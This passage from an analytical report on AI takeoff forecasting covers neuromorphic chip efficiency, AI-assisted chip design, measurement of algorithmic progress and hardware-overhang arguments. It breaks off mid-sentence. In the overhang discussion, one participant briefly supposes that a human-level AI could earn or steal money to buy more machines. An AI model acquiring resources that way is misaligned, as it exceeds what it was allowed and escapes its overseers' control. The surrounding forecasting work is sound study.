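The number of neurons per watt rose about fivefold over the same period, or roughly 35 percent a year. Leading clusters of ordinary AI chips improved their energy efficiency at almost the same rate, 34 percent a year. The brain runs $10^{11}$ neurons on 20 watts, or 0.2 billionths of a watt per neuron, and Darwin Monkey uses about 5,000 times as much per neuron. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that no existing approach comes close to the brain on this measure.

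Energy per synaptic operation (the processing of one spike at one synapse) seems more useful, because it measures work done. Intel's first Loihi used about 24 picojoules per operation. *ITP-STDP* (2026), which proposes a more efficient spike-timing learning circuit, cites a 256-neuron chip that used 12.7, and Zhu and colleagues report 4.9 for DarwinWafer. But these chips were made with different manufacturing processes and measured under different loads. Even DarwinWafer's own figures are hard to reconcile. Dividing its 100 watts by its peak rate of 64 trillion operations a second gives 1.6 picojoules, a third of the reported average, so the average probably comes from a lighter load. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) compares several chips, but it gives efficiency in arithmetic operations, synaptic operations or instructions, depending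 on the chip, and there is no fixed conversion between them.

### What the chips have learned

None of these figures measures learning. Intel tested Hala Point's energy efficiency by feeding random noise through a network, and described continual learning by language models as something for the future. Zhu and colleagues used DarwinWafer to simulate a mouse brain with 9.5 million neurons, but checked only how closely the simulated wiring matched the original (a correlation of 0.645). They left richer learning on the wafer to future work. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey runs a version of the DeepSeek language model, but doesn't claim the machine trained it. DeepSeek's full V3 model has 671 billion parameters, more than six times the machine's number of synapses, so the version on Darwin Monkey is probably much smaller.

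Chips have learned much smaller tasks. In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard beginner's exercise in machine learning. The chip ran both the learning and the simulation of the cart. During training it drew about 600 times less power than an ordinary processor and updated its weights 2.8 times as fast. Its attempts failed more often, but it still trained the same number of successful controllers in 51 percent of the time. If each attempt took the same number of updates, its success rate was about 70 percent of the ordinary processor's. Including failed attempts, it used more than 1,000 times less energy per successful controller.

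If a thousandfold gain held for large models, a data centre like Colossus 2 could do its present work with less than a megawatt. Ordinary clusters, improving at 34 percent a year, would need nearly 24 years to match that gain. This possible gain is the best reason to track learning hardware. But the cart-and-pole task needs only a tiny network, and much of the saving may come from keeping everything in the chip's own memory. A model too large for one chip would lose at least part of that advantage because data would have to move between chips.

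The Loihi 2 system in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2 via a Co-designed Spiking Neural* shows another limit. It recognises objects by comparing them with stored prototypes. Its full learning rule adjusts those prototypes over time, but that rule runs only in simulation. On the chip, the system writes each prototype once and never changes it.

Comparisons with ordinary processors can also mix the effect of the chip with that of the software. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports a 74-fold power advantage for Loihi 2 over a small Nvidia computer, but the two ran different networks, so the advantage can't be attributed to the chip alone.

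There is no consistent data series for hardware-level learning. A useful one would record, every year, the largest task that a chip learned from scratch without outside help, the accuracy it reached, the time and energy it used, and the same figures for the best ordinary chip. NeuroBench, a set of common tests that a large group of researchers published in 2025, could be a starting point, but it is too new to show a trend. Without such a series, nobody can tell whether progress in learning hardware is accelerating.

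### AI that helps to design chips

AI already changes its own hardware in a slower way, by helping engineers design the next generation of chips. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large components. It places them one at a time, then learns from a score based on the finished layout's estimated wire length and crowding. The researchers reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat ones that took human experts months.

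In 2024 Google DeepMind published figures on how its AI system AlphaChip had helped lay out three successive versions of Google's AI chip, the TPU. AlphaChip placed 10, 15 and 25 blocks of the design, with wires 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent shorter than in the human experts' layouts. Few other series measure AI's contribution to the hardware it runs on, but three data points from the company that built the system are weak evidence of a trend. Shorter wires save some energy and time, but they don't make the chip faster by the same percentage.

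Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older software. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the system in 2023 from what Google had released. In their tests, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often gave better layouts. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-design software company Synopsys, also criticised the original comparisons. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group had used much less computation, stopped training too early and skipped the initial training on other designs. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated it and let it stand with an addendum in 2024.

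The dispute matters more to chip designers than to forecasts of takeoff. Even if Google is right on every point, AlphaChip shortened wires by a few percent in one step of the design process, which is much too little to drive a takeoff.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, changes the circuits themselves. Language models propose edits to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the models then edit the best versions again. This is Thompson's method with much better-informed edits. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google planned to use the simplified circuit in a later TPU after engineers had checked that it still gave correct answers. Nvidia said in 2022 that its Hopper chips contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

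Later projects have used AI to design whole processors. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The company compared the processor's performance to that of a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The layout was based on an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could make the chip as designed. Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate far more of chip design.

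Progress through new chip designs is slow because each improvement has to be manufactured, but the improvements last and spread. Once engineers put a better multiplier into a design, every chip made from that design has it. Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, needed hours of further evolution to work in another corner of the same chip.

### Simulation and copying

Ordinary chips can run any learning rule anyone can write down. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity takes a few lines of code, and the full rule for Loihi 2 currently runs only in simulation. A chip with built-in learning may therefore learn faster or using less electricity, but it can't learn anything that an ordinary computer couldn't learn with enough time and electricity. Thompson's circuit is a partial exception because nobody could simulate its physics well enough to reproduce it, though any computer with a clock can perform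 its task of distinguishing two tones.

This weakens the claim that self-changing hardware is a separate route to takeoff. If its advantage is speed and energy, it belongs with other measures of computing capacity, and a large advance would look like an unusually good new chip. The hardware might also help less than expected. If built-in learning made half of an AI's work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would run only 1.8 times as fast. Rewiring also has diminishing returns, because the first good layout removes most of the waste.

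Speed and energy use can still determine which methods people use, as they did when graphics chips revived neural networks. If a new chip made continual learning a thousand times cheaper, developers might build systems that today's hardware could run in principle but that are now too expensive.

Systems that learn by rewiring their own hardware are also hard to copy. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" for learning that is inseparable from the device that did it, so the knowledge is lost when the device breaks. Digital computers avoid this by making every chip of a type behave identically, which lets an operator copy a trained model to a million machines. Making chips this reliable takes energy. Analogue components such as memristors can use much less, but no two are exactly alike, so weights that work on one device may not work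 on another. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes the trade-off as giving up easy copying to many machines in return for potentially large energy savings.

Hinton's solution was for one device to teach another by showing it many examples of its answers, which is much slower than copying weights. If Hala Point stores each of its 128 billion weights in one byte, a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them all in about ten seconds. If teaching a new analogue device took a month, and each trained device could teach only one other at a time, the number of trained devices would double every month, growing from one to about a thousand in ten months. Teaching many devices at once would be quicker, but each improvement would still take a month to spread. This would slow any takeoff that depended on copying a better AI onto existing machines.

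Most of the chips discussed here are digital, so operators can copy what they learn. That includes the weights in a Loihi 2 or a Darwin chip, though ordinary computers can also reproduce everything those chips do. Thompson hoped to make evolved circuits portable too, by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, but a circuit that works on all of them can't rely on the peculiarities of any one. The analogue devices that could save the most energy are therefore also the hardest to copy. One convincing demonstration that a digital chip can keep much of the thousandfold energy saving while training a model as large as today's leading ones would be a better warning of takeoff than several more doublings in the number of neurons, because operators could immediately copy what the chip learned.

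## How much progress comes from software, and whether it can be separated from hardware

A laboratory can improve an AI model by using more computation or by making better use of the computation it has. The finished model doesn't show how much each contributed. The difference matters for takeoff because a new training method can spread in weeks, much faster than the supply of hardware can grow. If most past progress came from software, a laboratory might keep advancing quickly on the machines it already owns.

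### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

If an old method needs $C_{\text{old}}$ operations to reach a fixed level of performance and a method from $t$ years later needs $C_{\text{new}}$, the total gain in algorithmic efficiency $E$ and the yearly gain $g$ are

$$E = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}, \qquad g = E^{1/t}$$

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as their fixed level. By 2019, researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less computation. That makes $g$ about 1.7, so the computation needed halved roughly every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown suggested that if efficiency ever took five years to double, that could be a sign that software progress had slowed.

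Hardware and software gains multiply, which is the idea behind effective compute. Suppose a laboratory's best 2025 model took $10^{25}$ operations to train, and 2026 methods reach the same performance with a quarter as many. If the laboratory also uses five times as many operations to train its 2026 model as it used for the 2025 one, effective compute has grown by a factor of $5 \times 4 = 20$. The new model should perform as well as one trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations using 2025 methods.

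On a logarithmic scale, software accounted for 46 percent of that growth and computation for 54 percent. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as many operations as the year before, better chips account for only 14 percent of the total, and the remaining 3.3-fold increase in computation came from spending more money.

The calculation assumes that the new methods are four times as efficient for models of all sizes. Experiments with chess programs give reasons to doubt this.

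### Chess on old and new machines

Chess program ratings go back decades, and many old programs still run. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate better software from software better adapted to big computers. A program written for a modern PC may depend on examining millions of positions per move, and such a program would have been no use on a 1995 computer.

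Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter cuts the new program's computation until the two are equally strong. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter gives the old program more computation until it catches up. In his hypothetical example, the new program needs only 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The same software progress would then be worth a factor of 100 by the first measure and 10,000 by the second.

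A forum member called Hippke had already tried something like the match on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he had Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, play 10,000 games against older programs and slowed-down copies of itself, then matched the slower speeds to old processors. Stockfish reached Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at the speed of a 1994 desktop PC. IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, to beat Kasparov in 1997.

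*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised Hippke's earlier estimate of when Stockfish running on a PC could have reached Kasparov's level to 1997. He had previously inferred Stockfish's speed on old PCs from general processor benchmarks, but this time he used measured speeds. The PC programs that existed then didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so better software was worth up to about ten years of hardware progress. Hippke also recorded how much strength Stockfish lost each time he halved its computation.

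| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

A copy with half the computation scores about 48 percent against the full version at the top of the table and about 13 percent at the bottom. The measurements are somewhat noisy, but doubling the hardware clearly helped far more on slow machines than on fast ones.

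Software progress was harder to measure by running old programs on new machines. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke set Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much. He therefore compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while good PC processors had become about eight times faster. Software thus accounted for five of the eight doublings in effective compute, or 62 percent.

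Software's share of the gain in rating points depends on the rating list. Eight times the computation gained the old version 189 points. On a list that includes many programs, the whole gap between the versions was 379 points, which makes software's share 50 percent. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play only each other, the gap was 631 points, which makes it 70 percent. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

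Christiano later compared a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about one-fiftieth of the computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the performance of 1995, but software looks more important for reaching that of 2015, because no practical amount of hardware would make the 1995 program that strong.

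Christiano thought the 50-fold figure was especially relevant to takeoff. A team with software from twenty years in the future could have matched the leader of 1995 with a fiftieth of the computation. That is a gain of only about 22 percent a year, though the gain would have been larger if measured against Deep Blue.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a simple formula for this behaviour. Suppose a program's rating is $\ln(\ln C) + t$, where $C$ is its computation and $t$ is time in suitable units, and hardware grows as $C = e^t$. The rating then rises at a rate of

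$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{1}{t} + 1$$

where the $1/t$ comes from hardware and the 1 from software. At $t = 0.5$ hardware contributes twice as much as software, and at $t = 10$ it contributes a tenth as much. Hardware and software each advance steadily, yet their shares keep changing, so a share measured in one decade may be wrong for the next.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle how much progress comes from software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49 and 94 percent of past improvement to computing power in fields including chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It also finds that steady improvement in these fields took exponentially more computation, much as in Hippke's table.

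Go programs show how software can contain the results of earlier computation. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural network program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core even when it barely looks ahead. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. This is an enormous software gain if we count only the computation used during play, but KataGo's developers trained the network with computation that nobody could have afforded twenty years earlier.

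### Estimates for language models

Most estimates of software progress in language models come from models that developers have already released, because nobody can rerun GPT-4's training with the methods of each later year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected hundreds of models and compared how well they predicted text. They fitted a formula that relates performance to model size, the amount of training data and the date. The effect of the date, after allowing for size and data, is their estimate of software progress. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

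Text prediction is only an indirect guide to what a model can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead measured performance with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their main estimate of software progress was sixfold a year, while two other analyses of the data gave tenfold and twentyfold.

In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grouped models of similar ability and found that the computation needed to train them fell by a median of 16-fold a year. After considering the weaknesses of the data, he settled on an estimate of 20-fold. In a 2026 review of this research for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gave a best guess of tenfold. The table uses the ranges from that review, which are 95 percent intervals for the two studies with formal fits and 80 percent intervals for the two personal guesses.

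| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times | 1.7 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 times | 2.4 times |
| Ho's review (2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 times | 3.2 times |
| Scher (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 times | 4.5 times |

All four central estimates are faster than the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, which at its recent rate would grow about 1.6-fold in six months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a lower range of two- to sixfold a year. The wide intervals are as important as the central figures, and they may still be too narrow, because each method has a problem that more careful calculation can't fix.

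Scher's approach depends on a few models at each level of ability. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Treating those two models as a trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of $5^{12}$ a year, or about 240 million. That figure is implausible, but less extreme errors of this kind are harder to recognise.

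Statistical fits don't rely on single pairs of models, but they usually assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best researchers, the fit can't separate the effects of the two advantages, and an error in the estimated value of computation will distort the estimate of software progress. Parker Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate, which Ho called potentially devastating. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated growth of about threefold a year, with a range from 2 to 40.

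Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several times a year, because different methods agree on at least that much. He also gives a comparison that is easier to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 in 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He uses the usual relation between training computation and MMLU scores to estimate that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

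### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. A small company can use this rate to estimate how soon it will be able to afford what the leaders did last year. Frontier progress is how much further the leaders can get with the same computation. Someone worried about takeoff needs the frontier rate, because a system far beyond human level would have no earlier model to catch up with.

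Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows how far the rate of progress in matching existing models can differ from the rate in building better ones. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, a Google language model, with only 3 percent of the computation. This apparent gain of about 33-fold required someone to train BERT first, and it didn't produce a better model than BERT. If a laboratory's largest run so far used $10^{25}$ operations, distillation may reduce the computation needed to match the resulting model without improving what the laboratory can do with its next $10^{25}$.

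Latecomers also know that the goal is reachable, can read about methods that worked, and can prepare for the benchmarks on which others will compare them. These advantages make catch-up progress faster than frontier progress. But the chess results suggest that a study of old performance levels could understate frontier progress. Modern chess software saved a factor of 50 at the level of 1995 but would look far more valuable at the level of 2015, and new AI methods may likewise help most at the highest levels. It is therefore hard to say whether Scher's figure is too high or too low for the frontier.

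According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 still did better on a range of benchmarks. Part of this improvement took more computation after training. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that letting a model reason before it answers improves performance about as much as using ten times the computation in initial training, but each answer then takes more computation, which figures for training leave out.

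### Gains that depend on scale

Researchers can also train small models and change one method at a time, instead of comparing finished models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it mattered. They used a small Transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models now use. They replaced newer components with older ones and measured how much more computation the network needed to predict text equally well. The components they replaced included the rule that adjusts the network's weights and the method for representing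 word order. Most of the newer components had each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. This can happen when two inventions both make training more stable, because the second has less instability left to fix. Multiplying the separate gains gives a modern Transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM, the type of network it replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. The researchers then added generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts for each token. The total still came to only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

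Next they compared the two types of network at different sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on text from the web, and recorded each network's loss, which is lower when it predicts text better. The best results for each type followed a curve of the form

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss fell faster as computation grew. A Transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, which means that the later improvements hardly changed the slope.

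To find how much computation an LSTM needs to match a Transformer, set the two losses equal. If the Transformer used $C$ operations and the LSTM needs $C_L$, then

$$\frac{C_L}{C} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold for very small networks and 29-fold at a somewhat better level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77-fold for the larger models of 2017.

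They found a similar effect in how developers divide computation between a larger network and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe that put most of it into the network. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the network about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind, whose test model was called Chinchilla, found it better to increase both by about the same factor. The change made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but it matters more as models grow.

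For networks trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical amount in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from software of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7 and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 percent of the gain. For networks trained with $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain may be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years.

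This creates a problem for any measure of software progress over time. Suppose developers keep using the same kind of modern Transformer, invent nothing, and increase their computation at the historical rate of about fourfold a year. Their algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a simpler Transformer. Both figures are correct, but an analyst could tell only from the second that software research had stopped.

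It also means there is no single correct way to divide the credit between software and hardware. Suppose a new method is worth a factor of 10 at today's scale and 24 with ten times the computation. A laboratory that adopts both the method and the extra computation increases its effective compute 240-fold. If it adopts the method first, software contributes a factor of 10 and hardware 24, and if it buys the hardware first, these are reversed. On a logarithmic scale, software's share is 42 percent in the first case and 58 percent in the second, although the resulting system is the same. Averaging the two shares would give a definite answer, but the choice to average is only a convention.

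The evidence for such large effects of scale is still limited. Ho mainly objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate about five powers of ten beyond their experiments, so the result depends heavily on the exponents they use. In their own checks, making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, with performance at $10^{16}$ operations unchanged, moves the total gain to as little as 485-fold or as much as nearly 36,000-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in all of these checks.

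The paper may understate how much depends on scale. It treats the mixture-of-experts design, in which a network uses only some of its parts for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies, one that puts the gain at 7-fold for $10^{22}$ operations and another that puts it at 20-fold for $10^{20}$. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with computation.

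### The part played by data

Better data also counts as software progress in most of these estimates, even when no algorithm has changed. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. Early developers used web pages largely as they found them, while developers now filter them heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models. Ho found this argument persuasive in his review for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would imply a nearly million-fold difference in efficiency. He doubted that changes in network design could explain so much.

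In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data was worth a factor of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

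Those factors multiply to 44, but changing the data and the recipe together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. This is a little surprising, because Patel and Han also found that the effects of data and recipe on benchmark scores were mostly independent.

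Their result may not apply to the largest models. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped less as computation increased, until it was best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think that better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible without failures, which wouldn't show up in tests on small models. Most of their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from choosing better pages must run out eventually. A forum post on Millidge's argument, *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, predicts that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will slow as a result.

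### Progress on fixed hardware

A rapid takeoff on existing chips would depend on software gains that don't require more computation. Both sets of experiments suggest that such gains have been smaller than the headline rates. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold yearly gain compares old and new methods at the same scale, and at that rate efficiency doubles in about 18 months. Forethought made a similar calculation from an earlier version of Gundlach's results, which put the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold if computation grew as it did. With computation fixed at $10^{18}$ operations, the gain was 155-fold. Fixing computation lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the 155-fold gain comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

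At one doubling every 13 months, six months of software progress on fixed hardware would yield less than a 1.5-fold gain. These rates come from small models and leave out most of what developers do after initial training, including the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in reasoning. They also date from a period when people did the research. AI might do it much faster, but whether the faster pace would sustain itself depends on the returns to software research.

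A laboratory with fixed hardware could also still enlarge its largest training run. If that run uses a tenth of the laboratory's computation, the laboratory could in principle make it ten times larger without buying more chips. An invention like the Transformer would then become about 2.4 times more valuable, but the laboratory could make this increase only once.

Limited computation would make new methods harder to find as well as less useful. A method that helps only in large models may look worthless in a small test, and many other ideas look good in small tests but fail at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described improvements of this second kind. Researchers with fixed hardware could run only a few large tests, so they might miss the best ideas or choose the wrong ones.

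There is also a case for faster progress on fixed hardware. Forethought points out that if each scale makes new methods worthwhile, experiments on tiny models can't show which methods are available to today's enormous ones. A laboratory that stopped buying chips now might still have many methods to discover that only work at its current scale. The same evidence can support a lower forecast, because past software gains relied on growing computation, or a more uncertain one, because the past may be a poor guide to methods that nobody could test before.

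Better data can also improve AI without larger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many past improvements in data were things automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of data and keeping what worked. Ho thinks better data explains recent progress more easily than scale does, because AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might drive rapid progress by themselves, but he expects a shortage of computation to be a strong constraint.

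## What it means if hardware runs ahead of software

In a hardware overhang, plenty of hardware is already available to run new AI software when it arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) points out that one powerful AI could then be followed almost immediately by a large number of them. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI would be expensive to run and would stay rare for a while.

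### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the argument from hardware trends that Moravec and others had made. In the version they considered, cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, and someone will probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

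*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), by Sandberg, uses "singularity" to mean an explosive growth of machine intelligence. Sandberg thought the hardware premise was pretty plausible. He found it moderately plausible that human-level AI would lead to an explosion, since operators could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. He saw the step from cheap hardware to software as the weak point, because hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but AI had improved far less.

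One explanation for hardware running ahead of software is that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that researchers have to take one after another. Important ideas are rare, and nobody can design the next experiment until the last one gives a result. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could achieve in one year what 1,000 could achieve in ten. If he was right, the software might arrive late and unpredictably while chip makers kept improving the hardware.

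A simple model shows why the delay matters. Suppose a project can first afford the computation for one copy of a human-level AI in year 0, and its budget buys $g$ times as much computation each year. If the software arrives $D$ years later, the number of copies the project can run on the first day is

$$N = g^D$$

If $g$ is 1.5, close to the long-run trend in computation per dollar, a project can run 58 copies after a 10-year software delay and about 3,300 after a 20-year delay. A project whose software is ready in year 0 starts with one copy and needs 17 years of hardware progress to reach about 1,000, while a project whose software arrives 17 years later can run that many immediately.

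Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that is at first no faster than hardware growth, while pessimists should expect a late, sharp one. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth takeoff. Sandberg thought a late, sharp takeoff was more dangerous, because it would follow years of disappointing results and leave most societies unprepared. His possible remedies were to speed up AI software, to develop brain emulation (running a scanned brain as a program) while hardware was still scarce, or to slow down Moore's law, though he didn't think any of them would be easy.

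Others concluded that developers should advance AI as quickly as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe.

If Shulman and Sandberg are right, the gap between the hardware and software trends is more informative about takeoff than either trend alone. Chip sales could be identical in their gentle and sharp takeoffs until the software arrives. Measuring the gap requires dividing the available computation by the computation one copy of the software needs, which nobody knows until the software exists. *Taboo “compute overhang”* makes a related objection to the whole concept. With good enough methods, human-level AI might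 need very little hardware, so saying there is "enough" hardware means little without stating how good the software is. For example, Hippke's chess experiments showed only decades later that an ordinary 1990s PC could have matched Kasparov.

### Whether developers would leave hardware unused

Katja Grace doubted that a large overhang would last until AI reached human level. She argued in *Superintelligence 6* that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, developers should already be using a lot of it. She applied the same reasoning to Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, arguing that an AI would probably have read most of it while still learning to read well. This has been true of language models, which developers trained on trillions of words from the web long before anyone considered them equal to an office worker.

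One participant replied that an insight could suddenly change what hardware is good for. The right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it does nothing useful until the last piece is in place, and then it can use every machine available. But the participant acknowledged that this attributes the sudden takeoff to a jump in software without explaining why such a jump is likely. The participant also considered whether a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more machines, and thought this would help nine people in a basement much more than a government project that already had plenty.

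Another participant expected the overhang to appear soon after human-level AI. Programmers usually get a new system working before they make it fast, and he had seen later improvements greatly speed up database queries and matrix calculations. He guessed that engineers could make a new AI run 1,000 times as fast and that a government or large company could supply 1,000 times as much hardware, for a millionfold increase within about two years. Grace asked why developers wouldn't have done most of that optimisation before they reached human level. Developers of today's models have a strong reason to optimise early, because every saving lets them serve more customers.

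Grace's objection is therefore strongest when AI improves through many small steps, each of them profitable. It also weakens Shulman and Sandberg's claim that a late takeoff can't be smooth. If software improved slowly but steadily, developers could use each year's extra hardware as it arrived, and no unused hardware would build up.

### Overhangs in other technologies

In debates about pausing AI, one concern is that developers might leap ahead after a pause if chips had kept improving. As a rough check against history, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched 135 performance curves and 21 case studies for technologies that stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then caught up rapidly because an important component had improved in the meantime.

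The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Two years of very fast progress followed, but the record never quite caught up with its old trend and soon stalled again. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, so in a more valuable technology someone might have used a comparable advance sooner.

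AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled staff move elsewhere while it lasts. The component may also stop improving if its main customer stops buying. The last reason is also a problem for Shulman and Sandberg's argument. In 2010, video game players paid for better graphics chips whether or not AI advanced. AI companies now buy so much of the most advanced hardware that a long stall in software would probably slow hardware growth too.

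AI Impacts' search provides more evidence about pauses than about missing ideas. AI Impacts excluded optical cables because their pause had a technical cause, but that cause makes them a better comparison for Shulman and Sandberg's argument. Most new generations of cable needed one major change. The fourth needed three at once, so it came late, and performance then rose rapidly until it returned to the old trend. A reader of AI Impacts also suggested that while research into the technology itself limits progress in many fields, AI may be limited mainly by computation, which will keep getting cheaper even during a pause.

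### How many copies could run

The machines that train a model can also run it, and training takes so much computation that they could run a great many copies. Take a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and assume that it lasts 100 days. The machines then do

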